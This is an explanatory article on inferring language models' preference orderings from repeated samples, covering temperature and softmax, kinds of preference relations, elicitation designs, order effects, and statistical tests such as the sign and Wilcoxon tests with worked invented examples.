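# Deriving preference orderings from repeated samples of language models

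## What does it mean for a language model to prefer one option to another?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, and it may give different answers when asked the same question more than once. A preference ordering ranks options from most to least preferred. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long used such rankings to describe people's choices, and researchers now derive them for language models as well, over investments, moral dilemmas, jokes, government policies and the kinds of work a model might do. They usually work from a large number of repeated answers. Concluding from those answers that "the model prefers A to B" requires both statistics and a decision about what that sentence means.

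### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the conversion (the "softmax") as follows:

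P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As τ falls towards zero, the probability concentrates entirely on the top-scoring token, and as τ grows, all tokens become about equally likely.

If a model must answer with the single token "A" or "B", the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where u_A and u_B are the model's scores for the two tokens and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore widens a lead but never reverses it. With the same scores, a model that picks A 64% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it about 91% of the time at temperature 0.25, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the temperature. The relationship is less simple when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each token of the reasoning is also sampled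 at random, and an early token can change which option the reasoning leads to.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces what remains to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server, affects that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can change the answer. Even a perfectly repeatable answer at temperature zero would show only which token scored highest, not by how much.

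Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude developers states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature, and that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Anyone studying the newer models has to accept the variation in outputs at the default temperature and sample repeatedly.

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference. Suppose one model picks A 95% of the time and another picks it half the time. One answer of "A" is less than twice as likely from the first model as from the second. But the first model would answer "A" twenty times in a row about one time in three, while the second would do so about one time in a million.

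This happens with people too. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same choice repeatedly often vary which option they pick, with no sign that their tastes have changed.

Repeated sampling estimates a choice probability, which is the probability that a model picks option A over option B under a stated way of asking. The estimate is the share of sampled answers that are A. The way of asking includes the wording of the question, the temperature and the order of the options, which is included because it can change the answer. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling. For closed models they have to count answers, as one would with human subjects.

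### Strict preference, indifference and incomparability

In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) apply a much older vocabulary for rankings to language models. In their example, someone is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a raincoat, a jacket, a laptop or a set of keys. The umbrella is better protection than the laptop, so this person strictly prefers it, written umbrella ≻ laptop. A ≻ B rules out both B ≻ A and a tie. The person is indifferent between the umbrella and the raincoat, written umbrella ~ raincoat, which means that the two rank equally.

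Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, but incomparable options do not rank against each other at all, even as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This person would surely rather lose one pyramid than all of them. If they were also indifferent between losing all the pyramids and losing the panda, they would have to prefer losing one pyramid to losing the panda, just as someone who is indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat, and prefers the umbrella to a jacket, must prefer the raincoat to the jacket. But if the options are incomparable, the person may still be unable to choose between losing one pyramid and losing the panda.

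A set of preferences is complete if, for every pair of options, one is preferred to the other or the two are tied. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu above, below or level with every other dish has complete preferences. Most diners don't have complete preferences and don't need them, because once they know which dish they want, they have no use for a ranking of the others.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefer tea to water. If they prefer water to tea instead, their preferences form a cycle, which no single ranking can represent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps, the collector has the original stamp again and is thirty cents poorer. Buchanan and Foster worry that a trading partner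 could similarly exploit a cycle in the choices of a model that manages money, at the expense of whoever the model is acting for.

Preferences that are complete and transitive form a weak order, which is simply a ranking with ties allowed. In the rain example it reads umbrella ~ raincoat ≻ jacket ≻ laptop ~ keys. Karnysheva and colleagues show why the ties matter. A software assistant built on a strict ranking, with the raincoat above the umbrella, would recommend the raincoat every single time to a user who does not care which of the two to take. (Terminology varies a little. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, call a complete and transitive set of preferences a total order, a name that more often implies the absence of ties.)

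Preferences that must be transitive but need not be complete form a partial order. For example, a traveller might rank one hotel above another only when it is both cheaper and closer to the station. A hotel at $80 and ten minutes' walk then ranks above one at $100 and fifteen minutes, but a third at $60 and forty minutes ranks neither above nor below the other two. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) judges models' rankings against a strict partial order, in which no option is preferred to itself, no two options are each preferred to the other, and preferences are transitive. A partial order is different from a partial preference, which is a clear lean towards one option that is far from unanimous or that appears only with some wordings, option orders or models.

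### From probabilities to relations

The simplest way to turn a choice probability into one of these relations is by majority. Buchanan and Foster count A as strictly preferred to B whenever the model is more likely to pick A than B, and as level with B when each has a probability of one half. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same rule for "at least as preferred as". They also make the comparison relative to a context, such as the information that a person choosing between an apple and a banana is allergic to apples.

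The majority rule has the advantage that, for single-token answers to one prompt, its verdict does not depend on the temperature. But because any two probabilities are either equal or unequal, the rule gives a verdict on every pair of options, which makes the preferences complete by definition and rules out incomparability. A forced choice, which allows only the answers A or B, has the same effect on the data, because a model with no ranking to express must still pick one. The majority rule also treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

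Cailloux and Destercke use a stricter definition, on which someone prefers A to B only if the attraction to A lasts over a reasonable stretch of time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. Completeness then becomes a claim that experiments can refute, and for people it fails. In one study they describe, researchers asked 104 subjects to choose between cleaning a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and cleaning it partly for $250,000 a year, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and the researchers worked out from that figure which programme each subject ranked higher. The two methods should agree, but only 12% of the second group ranked the complete clean-up higher.

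This stricter definition seems better for claims about what a language model prefers in general, while the majority rule is good enough for describing its answers to one particular prompt. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from wanting to make general claims based on answers to particular prompts.

A second difficulty is that a finite sample only gives an estimate of the probability that the model chooses an option. If it chooses an option in 52% of samples, the underlying probability might be 0.48, 0.50 or 0.55. If the answers show neither a clear difference nor a clear equality, the pair is undetermined. This describes the evidence so far and may change with more samples. Concluding that the model is indifferent requires positive evidence that the probability is close to one half.

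Treating "no difference found" as a tie also makes rankings inconsistent. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems tied with the next, but the first and last taste clearly different. Small samples from a model can produce the same pattern: B and C appear tied, C and D appear tied, but B clearly beats D. Choice probabilities therefore need their own versions of transitivity, called stochastic transitivity conditions.

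### The "as if" reading

Economists have argued about whether a preference ordering describes something inside a person, and the same question applies to language models. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. The proposal was influential, but most economists continued to think of preferences as mental evaluations.

For language models, the cautious reading is closer to Samuelson's. Chawla and colleagues say in a footnote that the model's behaviour can be explained *as if* preference orderings had generated it, but they make no claim about the mechanism. On this reading, an ordering is a summary of choices. It can be accurate and predict new choices well even if nothing in the model corresponds to a wish.

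The token scores inside an open-weight model resemble utilities, but they don't by themselves establish that the model prefers one option to another. Buchanan and Foster can point to these scores, and they prove that softmax sampling is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock and the option with the highest total is chosen. The token's score corresponds to the utility, and temperature scales the shock. But the score belongs to the label "A" at the end of one specific prompt, and a different prompt produces different scores. The scores within a single prompt form a ranking automatically, as any list of numbers does. Whether the rankings from many separate prompts are consistent with each other has to be tested empirically, because it doesn't follow from the softmax formula.

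In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of choices held back from the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a winning entry would lead a sponsor to fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom of that model's own ranking. If the rankings worked like motives, the models should have written better for the top outcomes. Excluding ties, judges who did not know which entry was which favoured the top-outcome entry 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The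 experiment tested only the quality of written work, but it shows that an ordering can summarise choices very well and still fail to predict behaviour in a related task.

### One model or many

Researchers use repeated sampling to learn either what a single model prefers or what a group of models prefers, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. The second is consistent with the encyclopedia's definition of preference, which allows the agent to be a collective.

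Suppose 64 out of 100 answers favour B over C. If they all come from one model, that model leans towards B but often picks C. If they come from 100 models, one answer each, the same total could mean that 64 models always choose B and 36 always choose C. With one answer per model, we can't tell whether individual models vary their answers or different models consistently prefer different options. Asking one model ten thousand times gives a very precise estimate for that model but doesn't measure the others in the group. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so different models choose different portfolios from the same investments. A claim about a group therefore requires a sample of models, plus a decision about which models belong to the group and how much each one counts.

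### An invented example

AI companies publish findings about which tasks their models favour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 expressed a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than the earlier Opus 4.8. It also found that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked for them to be checked against evidence of its internal states.

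A smaller study of the same sort might use one model and four tasks, A, B, C and D, which make six pairs. The researchers would present each pair to the model as a forced choice in 20 wordings, with both task orders for each wording. They would draw five replicates (samples from exactly the same prompt) for each combination of wording and order. That makes 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 answers per pair and 1,200 in all.

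| Pair | Answers for the first task | Answers for the second task | Share for the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 192 | 8 | 96% |
| A over C | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| A over D | 194 | 6 | 97% |
| B over C | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| B over D | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| C over D | 103 | 97 | 51.5% |

By simple majority, these counts give the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, with no ties or cycles. But C ranks above D by only 103 answers to 97, and changing four answers would reverse their order. A model that ignored the tasks and always picked whichever came first would choose C exactly 100 times.

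Perhaps B, C and D are all tied below A, although 128 to 72 looks lopsided for a tie. Or perhaps B beats C while D ties with both. That pattern is not a weak order because, as with the cups of coffee, the ties don't carry over: B ties with D and D ties with C, but B does not tie with C. A partial order could represent this pattern, with A ≻ B ≻ C and D below A but unranked against B and C.

The totals also don't show how the answers vary across wordings. The 128 answers for B over C could come from a mild lean towards B in all 20 wordings, or from 12 wordings that produce B every time, one that produces it eight times out of ten, and seven that produce C every time.

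## How are the answers collected?

Chawla and colleagues published a short algorithm for collecting answers, and many other studies use some version of it. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, US cities and radioactive isotopes. Each set has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the algorithm works through them one at a time.

### The elicitation loop

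For two jokes, the loop runs as follows.

1. Draw two different letters at random, say Q and F, and use them as labels for the jokes. Some models favour certain labels, such as "A", whatever the labels stand for.
2. Write the question in four wordings. Two of them cast the model as a professional comedian and two don't, and within each of these the request for the funnier joke has two phrasings. This guards against results that depend on one phrasing.
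3. Write each wording with the jokes in both orders, to balance out any order effect.
4. Send each of the eight resulting prompts to the model M times at its default temperature, because a single answer could be a fluke.
5. Find the chosen label in each answer. If the model reasons first, only its final choice counts. Discard any answer that names neither label.
6. Add one to the chosen joke's count of wins over the other.

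The result is a matrix of wins, with a row and a column for each item. For each pair, the share of comparisons that one item wins estimates the probability that the model chooses it over the other. What a win means depends on the question. In the runaway car question, the model picks the person to sacrifice, so the people with the most wins are the ones it protects least.

As printed, the algorithm draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model tends to answer Q rather than F, this should average out over 1,225 pairs with different letters, but a joke labelled Q still has an advantage within that pair. Drawing new letters for every prompt would fix this without adding any prompts.

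Discarding answers can also distort the counts, since models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases. Suppose a model picks A 45 times, picks B 15 times and refuses 40 times. Without the refusals, A's share is 75%. In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) assigned the rare non-answers to either option at random, which here would give A about 65%. Readers can't tell from either number that the model refused 40% of the time, so a study should report refusals separately for each pair.

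### Response formats

The loop uses forced choices, as do most studies of model preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, with options such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the model must also carry out the task it picks. One experiment offers two versions of a task, one with twice as many items, so the choice determines how much work the model does.

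A forced choice can't show whether the model would prefer neither option. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same pick-and-do question but also lets the model opt out. It sets the value of opting out at zero, so a negative value means the model tends to avoid the task when it can.

A forced choice can't record indifference either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. The researchers dropped them, which can remove weak comparisons but also most of the data, and ranked the values using the remaining answers. They then compared each ranking with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when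 both rankings came from forced choices. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so many of them that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

The rate of neutral answers also depends on how readily a model uses this kind of option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with no valid solution, so the correct choice was always "none of the above". GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and a Claude 4.5 model only 3%. Unlike preference questions, these problems had right answers, but a model that rarely chooses "none of the above" may also rarely choose "no preference".

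Numerical ratings need far fewer questions than pairwise comparisons, because the model scores each item separately. Ratings can't form cycles, but coarse scales create ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models rate texts from 1 to 9 and took the most probable score for each. GPT-4o gave both texts the same score in 17% of comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Many of these ties came from the scale rather than indifference, since the probability-weighted average of GPT-4o's scores still identified the text that people preferred in 72% of its tied cases. Ratings also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the scoring rubric changed the top-rated candidate on 15–41% of prompts.

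The format that needs the fewest queries asks for a full ranking in one answer. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) checked their test materials this way, asking GPT-5.5 to rank seven versions of a statement that they had written to be increasingly desirable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o matched human preferences about as well when asked directly for a list as when asked separate pairwise questions, but the direct list showed the most position bias of the three list formats they tried. A single list also can't show whether the model's pairwise choices are consistent, because a list can't contain a cycle.

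| Format | Questions for one pass over 50 items | Data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1,225 | Wins within each pair | Hides indifference |
| Choice with a neutral answer | 1,225 | Wins and neutral answers | Models differ in how readily they answer neutrally |
| Numerical rating | 50 | A score for each item | Coarse scales create ties |
| Full ranking | 1 | A complete order | Rules out cycles in advance |

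### Sampled answers or token probabilities?

When the answer is a single letter, researchers can read the token probabilities, as Buchanan and Foster did, and replace hundreds of samples with one query. They take the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the answer and divide P(A) by P(A) + P(B). *Social Priors* does this for every pair in both orders. Some closed models reveal only some of the token probabilities. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) could get only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is enough if both letters are among them.

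The division ignores probability on other tokens. Suppose "A" has probability 0.03, "B" has 0.01, and "I", the start of "I can't choose", has 0.90. The formula gives A a 75% share, although the model would almost always refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented what models went on to write, and warned against relying on them for sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers generally scored better than first tokens on a multiple-choice exam. Both papers tested models that are now old, but it is still worth sampling some full answers to check whether the two methods agree.

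Reading the first token works less well when a model reasons before it answers. The choice probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A | r)

The probability that a model chooses A after reasoning is the sum of P(r) × P(A | r) over all possible chains of reasoning r, where P(r) is the probability that the model writes r and P(A | r) is the probability that it then answers A. Suppose 64% of chains lead to A with 99% probability, and the rest lead to B with 99% probability. The model then chooses A about 64% of the time, but reading the letter probabilities after a single chain gives either 99% or 1% for A. The straightforward solution is to sample whole answers, including the reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this from partway through a chain, by sampling many continuations and recording the answer each one reaches.

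*Do Stop Me Now* took a shortcut with reasoning models by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go and reading the next token. This measures the model's choices without reasoning, and it may choose differently when it reasons. Ajayi and colleagues, for example, found that models' choices were more coherent with reasoning switched on.

Researchers can also ask the model for the distribution itself. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes two ways to do this, requesting either 30 draws in one reply or the percentages outright. The 30 draws are not independent, because the model can see the earlier ones when it writes each new one. The study used stated percentages, which had worked best in earlier research on reproducing human opinion. But a model that predicts survey results well could still be wrong about how often it would pick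 a given answer itself.

### How much information is in the spread?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the less probable answers are worth keeping. They had four models judge the quality of texts and compared two ways of reading the probabilities. One takes the most probable answer, or mode, and the other takes the probability-weighted average, or mean. In one example, two stories are scored from 1 to 5. The most probable score is 5 for both, so the mode gives a tie, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31, which favour the first story. The mean agreed with human preferences more often than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of model, format and dataset. This shows that the less probable answers carry useful information, although the study measured agreement with people, which is a different goal from describing the model's own preferences.

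They also found that reasoning narrows the spread of judgements. When GPT-4o had to pick the better of two texts, the standard deviation of its judgements (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.318 and 0.215. When the mean was used, models that gave scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, but reasoning usually helped models that picked a winner directly.

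The researchers generated one explanation per question, always taking the most probable next token, and then measured the spread that remained in the answers. A different explanation might have led just as firmly to the opposite answer, and only sampling several explanations would show whether that happens. This result therefore doesn't show that reasoning gives a model firmer preferences.

### Order effects

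In the invented example with four tasks, the model chose task B over task C in 128 of 200 answers. Suppose it chose B in 95 of the 100 answers where B came first, but in only 33 of the 100 where C came first. The two shares average 64%, which is the choice probability with the orders balanced. Half their difference, 31 percentage points, measures the order effect.

The order in which options are shown can have a large effect on a model's choice. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a model compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. It chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% of the time when it came second. The balanced share is the average of the two, 37.9%, and the order effect is half the difference, 17.7 points. Someone who only ever showed the human edit first would have concluded that the model favoured human edits. Repeating the question in the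 same order would not have exposed the problem, because those runs agreed 83–87% of the time.

The direction of the order effect varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries where the verdict changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these, and it picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and leaned less strongly towards the second position. GPT-4o-mini also clearly favoured the second position in this study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first-listed response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction measured on one task therefore can't be assumed to work on another. Newer models still show order effects. Of eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order effect in either of the two conditions tested.

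Some answers will change by chance alone when the options are swapped, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates how many. If a model picks its preferred option with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A higher rate of conflict suggests that the model is following position. A model that ignored the content and picked the first option with probability q would conflict with itself at a rate of q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. The paper estimates that about 88% of Gemma's choices in a single order follow the first position. Conflict rates below one half are ambiguous, since they could come from ordinary noise or a milder order effect.

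Most researchers ask with the options in both orders and pool the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues do. It is better to pool before deciding on a winner. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reason and then answer "better", "equal" or "worse", combining one verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on one benchmark. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking the most probable answer gave 73.1%. If the model strongly favours A in one order and slightly favours B in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but A still has the higher average probability.

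Wang, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *DracoGPT*, instead excluded every pair of charts on which the two orders conflicted, reasoning that such answers were mostly noise. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides some support for this. Four judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs whose verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47–51% of pairs whose verdict flipped. Even so, exclusion makes the model look more consistent than it is. With repeated samples, pooling seems better, because the shares preserve how strongly the model favored one option in each order. A strong order effect can also hide a real preference, so a flip does not show that the model has none.

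### Estimating errors without an answer key

Li uses swapped comparisons to estimate how often a model answers wrongly when the right answers are unknown. The method assumes that the texts have a true ranking and that each answer contradicts it with the same probability, ε. Asking about a pair in both orders then produces two correct answers with probability (1 − ε)², two wrong answers with probability ε², and a conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

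A text gets +1 for beating another in both orders, 0 if the two orders give different winners, and −1 for losing in both. Its Copeland score is the sum of these points over all its opponents. With five texts and no errors, the scores would be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Errors move the scores away from this pattern. Li simulates the process with values of ε from 0 to 0.5 and chooses the value that best reproduces the deviation in the real data across samples of different sizes.

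The estimate was 13% for GPT-4.1 mini comparing 100 short poems. Across six models, estimates for poems, advertising slogans and academic abstracts were below 20%, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans and abstracts. Estimates for meaningless paragraphs ranged from about 20% to 50%. Qwen's estimate was 50% on paragraphs of random words, where it picked the same position in both orders for every pair.

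If GPT-4.1 mini made independent errors at the estimated uniform rate of 13%, its answers would conflict on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs of poems, but they conflicted on 39%. This may be because most conflicts occur between poems of similar quality, where they hardly affect the overall ranking. Changing the prompt also moved the estimates by more than a third on average, and Li says they are not robust enough to such changes. Questions of taste may have no true ranking, in which case ε describes how far the answers depart from a single ranking.

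### The cost of precision

The number of queries is pairs × wordings × orders × replicates. In Chawla and colleagues' design, one replicate takes 1,225 pairs × 4 wordings × 2 orders = 9,800 queries per model and set of items, so ten replicates would take 98,000. Ajayi and colleagues compared seven versions of each statement with 30 fixed alternatives, which makes 210 pairs. They collected ten answers in each order, for 4,200 queries per statement and about 420,000 for all 100 statements. They ran every query at temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so the ten answers probably contain much less information than ten samples at a higher temperature.

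With n independent answers, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 0.98/√n. The margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 answers, 4.9 for 400 and about 1 for 10,000, so halving it takes four times as many answers. In the invented example, C beat D in 51.5% of 200 answers, with a margin of about 7 points. Distinguishing that share from an even split would take more than 4,000 answers for that pair alone. Because repeated answers all come from the same wording of the question, they are also not independent evidence of how the model would answer if the question were worded differently.

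The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues make 124,750 pairs, which would be too expensive to sample repeatedly. They chose pairs adaptively, asking next about those likely to be most informative, and got more accurate results than with the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A model fitted to these answers then predicts the answers for the remaining pairs. Because the model places every outcome on a single scale of utility, its predictions can't be used to check whether a single scale fits.

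## Which tests show that one option is chosen more often than another?

In the invented example with four tasks, the model chose B over C in 128 of 200 answers. A statistical test compares this result with what would be expected under the null hypothesis, which is that the model is equally likely to choose either option. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Most researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but a small p-value does not mean that the preference is strong.

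### Paired and unpaired samples

Samples are paired when each answer about one option is matched with an answer about the other from the same wording, scenario or model. A forced choice pairs the options automatically because both appear in one prompt, but with ratings, the researcher has to match each rating of one option with a rating of the other.

Suppose a model rates two jokes from 1 to 10 on how well each of eight audiences would receive them, and each score is an average over several replicates.

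| Audience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Second joke | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The ratings depend far more on the audience than on the joke, but most audiences rate the first joke slightly higher. The Mann-Whitney test, which is for unpaired samples, does not detect this difference. It compares every rating of the first joke with every rating of the second, for a total of 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons. Its statistic U is the number of comparisons in which the first joke has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. The null hypothesis is that both sets of ratings come from the same distribution, and the test assumes that all the ratings are independent. Here U is 35, barely more than half of 64, and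 p is about 0.8. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the eight paired differences, gives a p of about 0.039 for the same ratings.

Mann-Whitney is the right test for unpaired data. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise identical sentences and measured how models' judgements changed. They used Wilcoxon to compare the same names under two conditions, such as English and Chinese prompts, and Mann-Whitney to compare separate groups, such as male and female politicians. The same distinction applies to right-or-wrong answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* used McNemar's test, which is for paired data, to compare models on the same 360 problems, and Fisher's exact test, which is for unpaired data, to compare small problems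 with larger ones.

The choice of pairs also determines whether the result applies to one model across wordings, as with pairs from 20 wordings, or to a group of models, as with pairs from 20 models. Every paired test below assumes that the pairs are independent of each other, which is often doubtful when the prompts are nearly identical.

### Why avoid assuming a bell curve?

The best-known paired test, the t-test, divides the average difference by its standard error. With small samples, it requires the differences to follow a bell curve. Choices can't follow one because they take only two values, and ratings often cluster at the ends of the scale. In one set of 585 ratings from 1 to 5, published in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), 263 were 5s, 93 were 1s and only 27 were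 2s. Non-parametric tests don't require a bell curve because they use only which option won, or how the differences rank by size.

In practice the t-test often works well enough anyway. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated many small evaluations. For ratings from 1 to 5, the t-test gave false positives 4.7% of the time, against a target of 5%, and detected 49% of real differences. The figures were 4.1% and 47% for Wilcoxon, and 2.5% and 41% for the sign test. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) ranked models with both the t-test and Wilcoxon under three definitions of a pair, and the two tests' results differed under only one. A better reason to prefer the non-parametric tests is that they fit the question more closely, especially the sign test, which directly tests which option wins more often.

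### The sign test

The sign test counts the pairs that each option wins and drops the ties. The null hypothesis is that each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. If n pairs remain and the more successful option wins k of them, then

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, which means that it allows for a lean in either direction, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The only assumption, apart from the null hypothesis itself, is independence. The test works for any data that show which option won each pair.

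In the four-task example, each of the 20 wordings produced ten answers per pair of tasks. The results below count each wording as a win for the task chosen in more of its ten answers.

| Pair | Wordings won by the first task | Wordings won by the second task | Tied wordings | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| A and C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| A and D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |
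| B and C | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| B and D | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

For B and C, 20 fair coins can land in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and at least 17 are heads in 1,351 of them. That is a probability of about 0.0013, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.0026. C and D have a p-value of 1 because 9 to 8 is the most even split possible for 17 wordings. Showing that the model is indifferent between C and D would take a separate equivalence test.

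Testing by wording uses information that the totals leave out. The 128 answers for B over C could come from 17 wordings that favour B by 7 to 3 and three that favour C by 7 to 3. They could also come from the more polarised pattern mentioned earlier, in which nearly every wording produces the same answer all ten times. In that case B wins only 13 of the 20 wordings, p rises to 0.26, and there is much less reason to expect B to win under a new wording.

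*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) used sign tests to check whether models follow users' stated preferences less well as conversations get longer. The decline was statistically significant across all five context lengths for the GPT-5 models, but not for every model tested.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, 1992; first published in 1945) introduced a test that also uses the sizes of the differences. For the two jokes, it works as follows.

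1. Subtract the second joke's rating from the first joke's for each audience, and drop any differences of zero.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Equal sizes share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences (W⁺) and of the negative differences (W⁻). The test statistic is the smaller sum.

| Difference | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
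|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The negative differences have ranks 1 and 2, so W⁻ = 3 and W⁺ = 33. Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so a difference of any size is equally likely to be positive or negative, and all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. Only five of them give a negative rank sum of 3 or less: no negatives, rank 1 alone, rank 2 alone, rank 3 alone, and ranks 1 and 2 together. The probability of such a sum is therefore 5/256, or about 0.0195, and doubling it gives a two-sided p ≈ 0.039.

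With larger samples, software usually uses a normal approximation. For m nonzero differences, W⁺ has mean m(m+1)/4 and standard deviation √(m(m+1)(2m+1)/24) under the null hypothesis. For the jokes these are 18 and 7.14, so W⁺ is 2.10 standard deviations above its mean and p is about 0.036, close to the exact value.

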